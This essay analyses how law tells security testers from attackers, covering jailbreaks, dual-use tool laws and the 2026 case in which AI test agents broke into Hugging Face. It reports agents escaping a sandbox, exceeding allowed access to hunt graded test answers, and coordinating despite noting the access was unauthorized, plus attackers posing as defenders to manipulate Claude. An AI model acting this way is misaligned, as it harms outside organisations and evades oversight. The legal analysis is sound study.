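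Evidence of permission may depend partly on who asked for it. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues suspected that reputation and affiliation affected a company's willingness to grant permission, so they used two academics and two independent researchers in their experiment. They found a significant difference in how responsive companies were to the two groups.

One reply is that the law doesn't require testers to belong to an institution. Subsection (g) of the U.S. Code treats training or experience as an alternative to employment or study, so a self-taught tester with a history of responsible reports can satisfy that factor. The most useful records also take little effort to make. Anyone can write a one-page plan, email it to a friend and save their prompts, and a prosecutor can compare that plan with the company's logs whether or not it came from a university.

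This reply works better for records than for affiliation. A beginner has no history of reports, and a rule that favors experience makes it risky for beginners to gain experience. Researchers can also lose their affiliation when they need it. A researcher quoted in Lawfare discussed a case in which political pressure on a university led to layoffs and the closure of whole research programs. Prosecutors would do better to count affiliation slightly in a tester's favor when it explains the work, and to draw no conclusion from its absence.

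## What if testers and attackers use the same techniques?

Testers and attackers in AI largely work from the same material, so the attack itself is poor evidence of intent. Researchers publish lists of harmful requests so that others can measure safeguards against the same questions, and they often publish the jailbreaks that got through. Anyone can copy both. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, anyone can now also download software that runs AI agents through each step of an intrusion. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat an operation's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it.

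A realistic test also has to resemble an attack. If testers left out the disguised wording that attackers use, a safeguard could pass every test and still fail against a real attack. The researchers who sought a copyright exemption told the U.S. Copyright Office that they often had to bypass a model's safeguards to assess it.

Outsiders who see only the traffic therefore have to guess who is behind it. The security company GreyNoise runs honeypots, decoy servers that attract intruders so it can study them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its decoy AI servers recorded 91,403 attack sessions, which included two separate campaigns. In the first, someone tricked the servers into contacting outside addresses, a standard way for researchers to confirm a flaw. GreyNoise thought researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably responsible, but the campaign's scale and a burst of 1,688 sessions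 in 48 hours over Christmas made it suspect that they were pushing the limits of acceptable research.

In the second campaign, two internet addresses generated 80,469 sessions in 11 days. Many of the messages were just "hi" or a question about how many states the United States has. GreyNoise attributed this campaign to a professional attacker, mainly because both addresses had long histories of exploiting known flaws. It therefore judged the harmless-looking questions to be hostile and the break-in attempts to be probably research. Both judgments are plausible, but GreyNoise didn't report that anyone had confirmed either.

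Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, found a similar mixture when it collected working files from people's AI tools. Some of these people were writing malware or running criminal campaigns, and many others were doing bug bounty or vulnerability research. Talos called all of them "threat actors".

Counting techniques doesn't help much either. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The correlation between the score and the number of techniques was only 0.27 (1 would be a perfect match), and the figure for technical skill was 0.28. The median account used 16 techniques. The highest-risk group used 30, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more.

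The best single marker was moving from machine to machine inside a network. The 54 accounts that did this scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. But hired testers do the same thing to find out how far an intruder could get. The study can't show how well any marker separates attackers from testers, because Anthropic had already classed every account as malicious.

### Attackers who say they are testing

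Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the highest-risk group in that study. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

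The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and most of the tools were open-source programs made for security testing. Anthropic eventually detected them because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

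This story worked on Claude, which had only the operators' word. It would probably not have worked in court, because an investigator could have asked the 30 organisations whether they had hired the firm. A more careful impostor would claim to be an uninvited tester, because then there would be no client to ask. That is bad for real uninvited testers, who have to give the same explanation and also have no client to confirm it.

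Another attacker may have had better proof. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to leak it. This person claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, they could have shown a prosecutor that both companies had paid them for genuine bug reports.

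Cases like this weaken one of the few credentials available to a tester without an employer, a history of accepted reports. They also suggest that prosecutors should ask about the intent behind each act rather than whether the person is a tester or an attacker. The two reports may have been honest even though the extortion was plainly criminal.

Rapid7 has campaigned for legal protection for researchers, but its *Proposed security researcher protection under CFAA* warned that criminals "will claim to have good intent" to frustrate prosecutions and lawsuits.

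### A thousand accounts and one jailbreak

Suppose 1,000 accounts send the same jailbreak to a chatbot, and 950 of them belong to testers and 50 to attackers. Without other evidence, the odds are 19 to 1 that a given account belongs to a tester. The jailbreak doesn't change those odds, because every account in both groups sent it.

The company then adds a check based on other behaviour, such as how the account holder paid or what they asked next. The check flags 90% of the 50 attackers and 10% of the 950 testers, which comes to 45 attackers and 95 testers. Of the 140 flagged accounts, 68% belong to testers.

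Attackers can also learn what the check looks for. If they imitate testers well enough that it catches only 40% of them, the company flags 20 attackers and the same 95 testers:

| What the company goes by | Testers flagged | Attackers flagged | Testers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak alone | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| A check that catches 90% of attackers | 95 | 45 | 68% |
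| The same check after attackers adapt | 95 | 20 | 83% |

The share of attackers among the accounts that pass the check also rises, from 5 of 860 before the attackers adapt to 30 of 885 afterward.

The share of flagged people who are testers depends heavily on the proportion of accounts that belong to attackers. If 500 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to attackers, the original check would flag 450 attackers and 50 testers, so the share would be only 10%. Companies rarely know the real proportion, and they can't work it out from the accounts they have banned. So even a company that knows exactly how often its check is right about each group may not know whether most of the people it flags are testers.

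The harm from these errors depends on what the company does with flagged accounts. Answering a question about their work is a small burden for testers. But if the company reported all 140 people to the police, 95 testers would come under suspicion for something thousands of researchers do.

### How a trial differs

A court has much more evidence than a company that has only logs. Investigators can search a defendant's computer, read their messages, trace their payments and question the people they worked with. Prosecutors also have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, a far higher standard than any sensible company would use for a warning.

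The same invented accounts give a rough idea of how much evidence that takes. Courts don't put a number on reasonable doubt, but suppose a jury needed to be 95% sure, which means odds of 19 to 1. The odds that a randomly chosen account belongs to an attacker start at 1 to 19, so the evidence as a whole would have to be 361 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a tester.

The company's original check is only 9 times as likely to flag an attacker. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would make the jury 81% sure, and a third more than 97% sure. A court can therefore reach a safe verdict by combining several facts that are each far too weak alone.

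The calculation works only if the facts are independent, though. A tester who is afraid of being sued might use a false name, open a second account and delete the chat history, all for that one reason. If the jury counted these as three separate signs of guilt, it would be much too confident.

A trial also takes place after the event, when it may be clear what the person did with the results. Attackers can copy a tester's behaviour quite easily until they have to profit from the attack. A thief eventually has to sell or use the data, and an extortionist has to make a demand. Spies are harder to catch this way because they may only need to read what they took. A company usually has to decide whether to block an account before any of this happens, and waiting for better evidence could allow the harm.

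For these reasons, a high error rate in a company's check doesn't show that courts are equally bad at judging intent. But an investigation can harm a tester even without a trial, and it may start with evidence no better than what the check uses.

### Laws on tools with two uses

Governments faced the same problem with hacking software long before chatbots. A program that searches a network for ways in helps both the network's owner and an attacker. Several countries responded by making it a crime to handle such tools while intending to misuse them.

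Many of these laws come from Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime. The article requires countries to punish people who make, sell, obtain or distribute tools for computer crime, if they intend the tools to be used for an offence such as illegal access. Article 6(2) excludes people with other purposes, such as authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

The treaty's drafters considered and rejected two simpler rules, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. One would have covered only tools designed exclusively for crime, but the drafters thought prosecutors would hardly ever be able to prove that. The other would have covered every tool and relied entirely on the person's intent. As a compromise, the treaty requires that the tool be designed or adapted "primarily" for committing an offence and that the person intend a criminal use.

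The word "authorised" limits the value of Article 6(2) to testers. Someone who obtains a tool to get into a closed system without permission intends illegal access, one of the listed offences, even if they want to improve the system's security. The treaty lets countries require a "dishonest intent" for illegal access itself, partly because critics had pointed out that some intrusions caused no danger or exposed weaknesses. In a country that took up this option, an honest purpose could help an uninvited tester much more.

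### The British law

The United Kingdom passed its version, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, in 2006. The original text, *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer misuse offences*, made it a crime to obtain a tool only if the person did so with a view to its being supplied for criminal use. The current text, *Computer misuse offences*, also makes it a crime to obtain a tool intending to use it for an offence oneself. The maximum sentence is two years. The law covers any "program or data held in electronic form", so a text file of jailbreaks could count if the planned use would be an offence.

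People who share tools face a further risk, because it is a crime to supply a tool while believing it is "likely" to be used for an offence. Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, wrote in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Hacking tool guidance finally appears* that almost every hacking tool has good and bad uses, and that the difficulty is with distributing them. He recalled that the Home Office had suggested "likely" would mean a 50% chance.

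Even that figure doesn't settle whether to assess the risk of each download separately or of all downloads together. Suppose a researcher posts a jailbreak and 5% of the people who download it are attackers. Any one download will probably do no harm, but after 14 downloads it is slightly more likely than not that at least one attacker has it. Assessing each download separately would protect nearly everyone who publishes a jailbreak, while assessing them together would protect almost nobody.

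*Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, says that possessing a tool that attackers could use is not an offence by itself. Supplying one is an offence only if the supplier believed it was likely to be misused, and suspicion is not enough. Prosecutors should consider what the tool does and whether the supplier thought about who would use it, for example by sending it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals instead of posting it openly. They should also consider whether it was developed solely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, whether many people have installed it or use it legitimately, and how its use in the offence compares with its original purpose.

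These questions suit an established security product better than a new jailbreak that a student shares for free. The Computer Crime Research Center reported Clayton's early objection that asking whether a tool is for sale ignores how much software is free. The guidance also tells prosecutors deciding whether a charge is in the public interest to weigh how sophisticated the offence was, which made more sense when sophisticated techniques took years to learn.

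### The German decision

Germany's section 202c, in force since August 2007, makes it a crime to prepare for data theft or interception by making, obtaining or distributing a program "whose purpose" is to commit such an offence. Security professionals feared the law banned their tools, and three people filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court. One managed a company that ran penetration tests for clients, one taught computer security in Berlin, and one used a version of Linux that came with a network scanner.

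The court refused to hear the complaints but gave testers much of what they wanted. In BVerfG's *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the judges held that a program's purpose is different from what it can do. The law covers a program only if its developer made or modified it to commit these crimes and that intention is outwardly visible, perhaps in the program's design or in how the developer advertises it. It does not cover a tool just because the tool is useful for crime, even especially so, and therefore did not apply to the teacher's tools or the Linux user's scanner.

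The manager's company also obtained real malware from dubious internet forums. The judges accepted that the law could cover such malware, but the company wasn't preparing a crime because it used the malware only in tests its clients had agreed to. The judges suggested that the company could further reduce its legal risk by documenting its procedures and its clients' permission. Posting the malware openly would increase that risk, because someone who expects strangers to misuse a program and accepts that outcome can be guilty even if their own purpose is lawful.

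The teacher's case could have tested that rule. He offered his tools on a public website and knew that a few students had misused them. The judges didn't decide whether he had accepted this misuse, since the law didn't cover his tools.

The German test is hard to apply to jailbreaks. A researcher could write one to test a chatbot, and a criminal could write the same words for a different purpose, to sell to other criminals. Someone who finds the text on a forum may not know who wrote it first. It is also doubtful whether a few sentences of ordinary language count as a "computer program". The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that the purpose of even ordinary software depends on how someone uses it.

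### How well have these laws worked?

Tests of intent seem to work reasonably well for hired testers. In both countries, a professional with a client's permission has a clear defense, and in Germany the highest constitutional court has said so. But the defense depends mostly on that permission. A professional who used the same tools on a stranger's network, for the same good reasons, would lose that defense.

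People who publish tools have less legal security. CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) called the revised British guidance a step forward but argued that only a change in the law could give researchers the comfort they need. Publishers are uncertain partly because they have to predict what strangers will do with their tools, so their own good intentions don't settle whether publishing is legal.

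It is harder to say whether the laws have stopped attackers. The Chaos Computer Club argued that criminals could still get their tools online and from abroad, while the law made defensive work more difficult. The club had an interest in saying so, but the growth of free attack software since then suggests it was largely right about availability. A law could still help punish people who supply criminals, even if the tools remain easy to find.

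The known cases show little about how courts would treat a defendant whose intent was unclear. The British guidance cites Lewys Martin, who pleaded guilty to a section 3A offence and to offences over attacks on the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and the Kent police. The attacks made his intent obvious. The German decision came in a case brought by people who faced no charges. In both cases, as in most of the American prosecutions, the court did not have to decide whether someone who claimed to be testing really was.

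### The case for asking about intent

Despite these difficulties, the law often relies on intent. Many crimes differ from lawful or less serious acts only in what the person meant to do. Someone who enters a building without permission is trespassing, but if they enter planning to steal, they are committing burglary. Similarly, under British law, knowingly accessing a computer system without permission carries up to two years in prison, but up to five if the person meant to use the access for a more serious crime, such as blackmail. The higher maximum applies even if the blackmail never happened.

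The law can sometimes avoid the question by banning an object. German commentators read the law on counterfeiting equipment as covering only things that are useful solely for counterfeiting, which excludes an ordinary colour copier. A jailbreak is much more like the copier. Banning it would stop testers from working, and allowing it for everyone would let attackers prepare without legal risk, so a law that treats the two groups differently has to be based on something besides the jailbreak.

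Purpose is also the best explanation of why attackers deserve more blame. Suppose two people send the same jailbreak to the same chatbot without permission, and the police stop them before either causes any harm. One was going to report the jailbreak, and the other was going to use the resulting malware on a hospital. If the second person is more to blame, as nearly everyone would agree, it can only be because of what each intended.

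A law based only on harm would wrongly treat the two people alike, and it might punish a careful tester who accidentally crashed a server more severely than a would-be poisoner whom the police caught in time.

Intent may be the right thing to ask about but too hard to discover. That is a serious problem for a company that has to sort all 1,000 accounts, but less serious for a criminal court, which doesn't have to sort everyone. If prosecutors convicted 10 of the 50 attackers and none of the 950 testers, they would miss 80% of the attackers, but every conviction would be correct. Criminal courts accept missing many offenders to protect innocent people.

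That defence works where bad intent is part of the crime, as in fraud or extortion, because a jury that can't tell whether the intent was bad must acquit. It is much weaker against the CFAA's basic access offence, where doubt about a tester's purpose doesn't protect the tester.

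## Whose intent counts when an AI agent breaks in during a test?

In nearly all the cases so far, a person chose which system to get into. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by running commands themselves) broke into several organisations' computers during tests run by the agents' makers. The staff running the tests wanted to measure the agents' hacking skills and hadn't chosen any victim.

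### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, gave the first public account of the intrusion on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Over a weekend, an AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

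When its staff tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff had to use an open-weight model, which they could run on their own machines.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been running ExploitGym, a test in which agents break into flawed software to retrieve a hidden answer, and had prompted them to pursue advanced attacks. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and had made the models less likely to refuse. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet.

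In its technical report, OpenAI says many of the tasks may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Some agents exploited the package service to get online on July 8 and then looked for the answers at Hugging Face. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed.

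Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of parts of its network and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into public datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The evaluation group METR counted about 700 agents in the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

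The agents gained nothing by breaking in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the hidden answer, but they had read online that the grader also checked how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

The agents' written reasoning sometimes reads as if they suspected they were doing something wrong. One agent noted that it was attacking an outside company and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers until a different agent posted "GO" on an improvised message board. A few agents refused to take part.

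Nobody was reading the agents' reasoning at the time. OpenAI had a system for monitoring it but hadn't used that system in these tests. It later found that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. An alert about unusual credential use on July 19 led to an investigation, and the next day staff found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack.

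### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review transcripts of its own security tests. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the production systems of three outside organisations. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three hadn't noticed. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and it blamed a configuration error that had left some test environments connected.

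Some of the prompts also told the models they were in a simulation, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), so a real company's server would have looked like part of the exercise. In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by its models on real websites.

### Did anyone intend the access?

The simplest argument against a charge is that the basic offence in (a)(2) requires intentional access, and no person decided to enter anyone's computer. Techdirt describes this as the general view among commentators. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department lawyer who helped write the policy on good-faith research, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute.

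Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the accounts of the incident, they would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

That is a fair description of the conduct, but the substitution also adds a state of mind, which a prosecutor lacks. A company can be guilty of a federal crime that an employee commits on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit, because the law can attribute the employee's state of mind to the company. An agent's written reasoning may resemble a state of mind, but no court has treated it as one.

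The same substitution gives a different result for Anthropic. If a client told a contractor that everything on a network was a practice target, and the contractor then broke into a real company by mistake, the contractor would have a good defence because he was wrong about the facts that made the access unauthorized. So if the agents' reasoning counted, OpenAI would look guilty and Anthropic might not, even though apparently no one at either company knew that the models had entered someone else's system.

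If an agent's reasoning counted, a company could also reduce its legal risk by training its models to stop writing down their doubts, which would make the models harder to monitor.

The argument that nobody intended the access would weaken once a person knew about it. If an engineer had read the "arguably unauthorized" message on July 11 and left the agents running, a prosecutor could argue that the later access was intentional. OpenAI says it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, a week after the break-in ended. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed how the models behaved, but that doesn't settle what particular employees knew, so a prosecutor would also want to see the staff's messages.

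### Could the tests have been reckless?

Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could use (a)(5)(B), which covers reckless damage. They argue that a company takes a known risk if it tells a powerful model to exploit software, turns off its safeguards and leaves it some route to the internet. OpenAI's own chronology gives them more to work with than they had when they wrote in early August:

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
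|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The significance didn't reach the leaders who handled the July alert |
| June 27 | Agents scanning the research network and using the package service to move around it | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes |
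| July 7 | No new alert reported | Security tests resumed |
| July 19 | Unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests |

The decision to resume on July 7 is probably the most damaging fact for OpenAI. Its staff had just learned that agents could take over the one service connecting the sandbox to the outside. In the company's favour, the staff had repaired what they found and reported the flaw to the software's developer. The agents later escaped through a different flaw that nobody knew about. A jury could reasonably see this as recklessness or as an inadequate repair made in good faith.

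Much would depend on whether a court could add together what the company's employees knew. One team had seen forbidden internet access in May, and another dealt with the takeover in July. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit let jurors combine different employees' knowledge, but other courts have been wary of combining several innocent states of mind into a guilty one.

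Damage would probably be easier to prove, because the definition includes altering a system, and the agents modified a private code repository and forced Hugging Face to rebuild servers. Even so, Techdirt thinks the lack of serious harm helps the companies, and it may well make prosecutors less interested.

The larger problem is that (a)(5)(B) requires intentional access, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Cohen and colleagues quote this requirement, but they focus on the risk the company took and don't explain who intended to enter Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack practice targets inside the sandbox.

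Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, suggested to Johnson how this gap might close. He argued that only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this, and that after several incidents, another incident would be at least "knowing". Anthropic found its three intrusions by looking back through transcripts, so they may have happened before anyone knew about OpenAI's. His argument is therefore stronger against a company that ran a similar test after July 21.

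Even then, a company that knows agents can break out may not know that they will. Suppose one test run in 1,000 leads to a break-in. The company can expect any particular run to be harmless, but over 5,000 runs the chance of at least one break-in is above 99%. The company would then be almost certain that its testing would harm someone, without knowing who or when. Criminal law doesn't usually treat that as intent. A construction firm may be nearly sure that a worker will die at some point in decades of building, but it doesn't intend the death.

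A prosecutor could instead argue that the company avoided finding out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed a rule from criminal law, the Supreme Court held that people can count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Leaving the monitor off looks a little like deliberate avoidance, but OpenAI was already monitoring much of its other work, so an oversight is more likely than a plan to stay ignorant.

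### How far does the Morris case help?

Cohen and colleagues also point to Morris, whose worm spread without further direction from him. His case helps prosecutors on harm, because they didn't have to prove he intended it, but it doesn't help them prove intent to access. Morris wrote and released his worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI built a sandbox to keep its agents in, even if the sandbox was too weak.

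Cohen and colleagues' other example, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same limit. A federal court in Georgia let a CFAA claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had allegedly caused unintended damage, but the carmaker had chosen to send the update to those cars.

Morris would apply much better to a developer who tested an agent by letting it loose on strangers' websites to see which ones it could break into. The developer wouldn't need to choose each site, just as Morris didn't choose each computer. An honest research purpose wouldn't help the developer much.

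### Amazon v. Perplexity

On August 4, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the Ninth Circuit ruled on who "accesses" a computer when someone uses an AI agent to do it. The case was a commercial dispute, not a test. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents weren't allowed in the Amazon store. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself to websites as an agent, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

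Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA. In March a district judge said the question was close but ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The appeals court suspended that order and then cancelled it.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), Judge Milan Smith reasoned from the text of the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person, which in law includes a company. The Assistant could therefore not be the one accessing Amazon, because "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court then had to decide which person had used the tool to access Amazon.

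The answer depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own computer and is the only part that communicates with Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to click. Following *Van Buren*, Smith treated access as entering a system, and concluded that the user had entered Amazon's with the Assistant's help. Perplexity had not, because it only received screenshots and sent instructions.

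Smith added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. He also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers guilty of helping Perplexity break in.

Amazon had a supporting precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter, even though users had agreed to the messages. Smith answered that the earlier judges had assumed there was access and had considered only whether there was permission.

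### What the ruling means for a company's own test

When a developer tests its own agent, no customer is directing it. If the agent is only a tool and some person must have accessed the system, the obvious candidate is the company that started the test. OpenAI's agents worked from OpenAI's machines and reached Hugging Face through relays, not through a customer's browser. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that the result may differ when agents contact another company's servers directly.

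The ruling could therefore help a prosecutor show that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, but not that it meant to. Perplexity, by contrast, knew that Amazon objected and deliberately carried on, but the court decided that it probably hadn't accessed anything.

Smith expressly left open whether a company might control an agent closely enough to enter a system through it. How much control OpenAI had is debatable. It wrote the prompts, started the runs and could have stopped them, but the agents picked the target and took some directions from each other. The opinion also came at an early stage of a civil case, and Smith limited it to the facts before the court. He did not decide whether companies can be liable for their agents under tort law. Tort liability may matter more to victims, since a negligence claim wouldn't require Hugging Face to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

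Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, criticises the court for relying on which machine the agent runs on, because agents increasingly run on the provider's servers. Wu would ask who the agent was acting for. An agent doing what its user asked would normally carry the user's permission, unless the provider had begun using the access for its own purposes. Wu also argues that intent has to come from a human principal, because current AI systems don't have intentions as people do.

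Applied to the July tests, this makes OpenAI the principal, since it alone set the task. It is less clear what follows when the agents abandon that task. OpenAI wanted them to find flaws themselves, but they set out to steal the answers instead. Employers have long faced a similar question when a worker strays from the job, and they can sometimes avoid paying for the resulting harm. Wu's proposal mainly concerns providers who misuse a customer's access, so it doesn't address how far an agent that strays from its task should still count as working for its developer.

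### Changing the law

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents on September 30 (LaCasse, 2026, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that its chairman, Josh Hawley, a Republican, used the hearing to promote a bill on company liability, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the bill by the evening of October 1 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

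According to 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a news report from Taiwan, the AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA to cover both operators and developers of agents. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face it if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent was able to hack. Both the US attorney general and state attorneys general could enforce the law.

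The rule for operators might not cover OpenAI's July tests, because it still seems to require someone to know what the agent will do. The rule for developers would be much easier to apply. Any company that runs a test like ExploitGym knows its agent can hack, since that is what the test measures. So a case would depend almost entirely on whether the precautions were reasonable, and the company's purpose would hardly matter.

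"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is unusual for a crime that could send executives to prison. It could also cover developers of free security-testing agents, whose products can hack by design. The law would need to define reasonable precautions for such tools.

Bailey doubted that such an amendment would help, partly because the CFAA is meant to be technology-neutral. Other proposals don't address intent. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct a federal standards agency to publish guidance on securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their models down, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

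The California Attorney General has opened an inquiry into OpenAI, but no one had filed criminal charges by October 13, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). President Trump's June order on AI-enabled hacking makes enforcement a priority but doesn't specify whose intent a prosecutor would have to prove.

### Records of risk decisions

Hardly anyone disputes that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models. But a court can learn very little from that about how they handled the danger, because a careful company and a careless one could have the same purpose. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards before making it, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. Cohen and colleagues think this record can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness.

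The record would be better evidence than a statement of purpose because a court could compare it with what happened. Suppose staff recorded that the sandbox's only outside connection was the package service, that they had tried to break through it and failed, and that they would stop the run if any agent reached the internet. The logs would show whether they kept to this. A memo containing only "risk low, approved" would be very weak evidence, and lawyers could easily produce hundreds of them.

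Good records can also be used as evidence against the people who keep them. If a manager wrote that agents might escape and attack a stranger, then approved the test with no further precautions, the memo would be strong evidence that the manager knowingly took the risk. Recklessness depends on what people actually knew, so a company that doesn't monitor its agents or write anything down may look less guilty than one that does. A standard based on what the company should have known would largely remove that advantage.

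Records of containment also matter because attackers could use the same excuse. A criminal or a spy agency could give an agent vague instructions, put it in a sandbox with an obvious hole and later call the intrusion an accident. Hugging Face's log might not have exposed the lie. OpenAI's story is believable mainly because the agents were looking for test answers, the company had reported the first flaw to the software's developer before the break-in, and it told Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the intrusion.

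Those facts are good evidence that OpenAI wasn't an attacker, but much weaker evidence that it was a careful tester. The most useful document for judging how careful it was would be a note from June 27 explaining why the on-call staff thought the run could safely continue.

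## Do laws based on conduct or official permission work better?

Some European rules for testers depend more on what the person did than on why, such as how much data they opened and how soon they reported the flaw. Under other rules, officials decide in advance who may test. A good test of these rules is the case of the customer who used hidden instructions to open 12 strangers' files through an AI assistant and sent an unsigned report about three weeks later, because the logs fitted both an honest and a dishonest explanation.

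### The Dutch prosecutors' questions

Breaking into a computer is a crime in the Netherlands, and Dutch law has no exemption for researchers. Since 2013, though, the Public Prosecution Service has told its prosecutors to ask whether a person who claims to be an ethical hacker acted in an important public interest, whether the conduct was proportionate (they went no further than they had to), and whether they could have shown the flaw by less intrusive means.

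A court had just considered similar questions in the case of Henk Krol, a politician. In 2012 he accessed a medical laboratory's patient records with a login that someone had passed on to him. The judges accepted that exposing poor protection of medical records served the public interest, but they convicted him and fined him €750 because he had opened and printed more patients' files than he needed to show the problem.

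In October 2020, Victor Gevers guessed the password to Donald Trump's Twitter account, which he said was "maga2020!", and tried to warn Trump's campaign and the US authorities. The White House and Twitter denied that he had got in. Dutch prosecutors concluded that he had, but decided in December 2020 not to charge him because he had met the criteria for an ethical hacker.

Both men said they wanted to expose weak security, so the main difference was how far each went. The comparison is imperfect because a court decided Krol's case while prosecutors decided Gevers's. Gevers was also a well-known researcher with a long record of reporting flaws, which may have made him easier to believe.

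Prosecutors can answer the questions about proportionality and less intrusive means largely from logs. The public interest question depends partly on motive. Anyone can judge whether a flaw mattered to the public, but prosecutors must also decide whether the person acted for that reason.

The customer with the 12 files would probably struggle to show that their actions were proportionate. One file was enough to prove the flaw, and the customer could have tested it with two accounts of their own, without exposing anyone else's data. A prosecutor could reach that view without deciding whether the customer wanted the payroll list as proof of the flaw or meant to steal it.

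### Fixed conditions in Belgium and Portugal

Belgium went further and put protection into a statute, which took effect on February 15, 2023. People who look for flaws without the owner's permission commit no hacking offence if they have no intent to defraud or cause harm and do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw. To qualify, they must also report the flaw to the system's owner and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national agency, and may not publish it without the agency's consent.

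The 2023 version required researchers to report as soon as possible. The law that replaced it in October 2024 requires a brief notice within 24 hours of discovery and a full report within 72 hours. It has no separate rule on payment, but the agency treats a demand for money the owner hadn't agreed to beforehand as a sign of fraudulent intent.

Belgium's intent condition is easier to meet than the US Justice Department's. Belgium requires only that a researcher had no bad purpose, so someone who hacks for the challenge or to show off can still qualify. The word "solely" in the American policy leaves less room for mixed motives.

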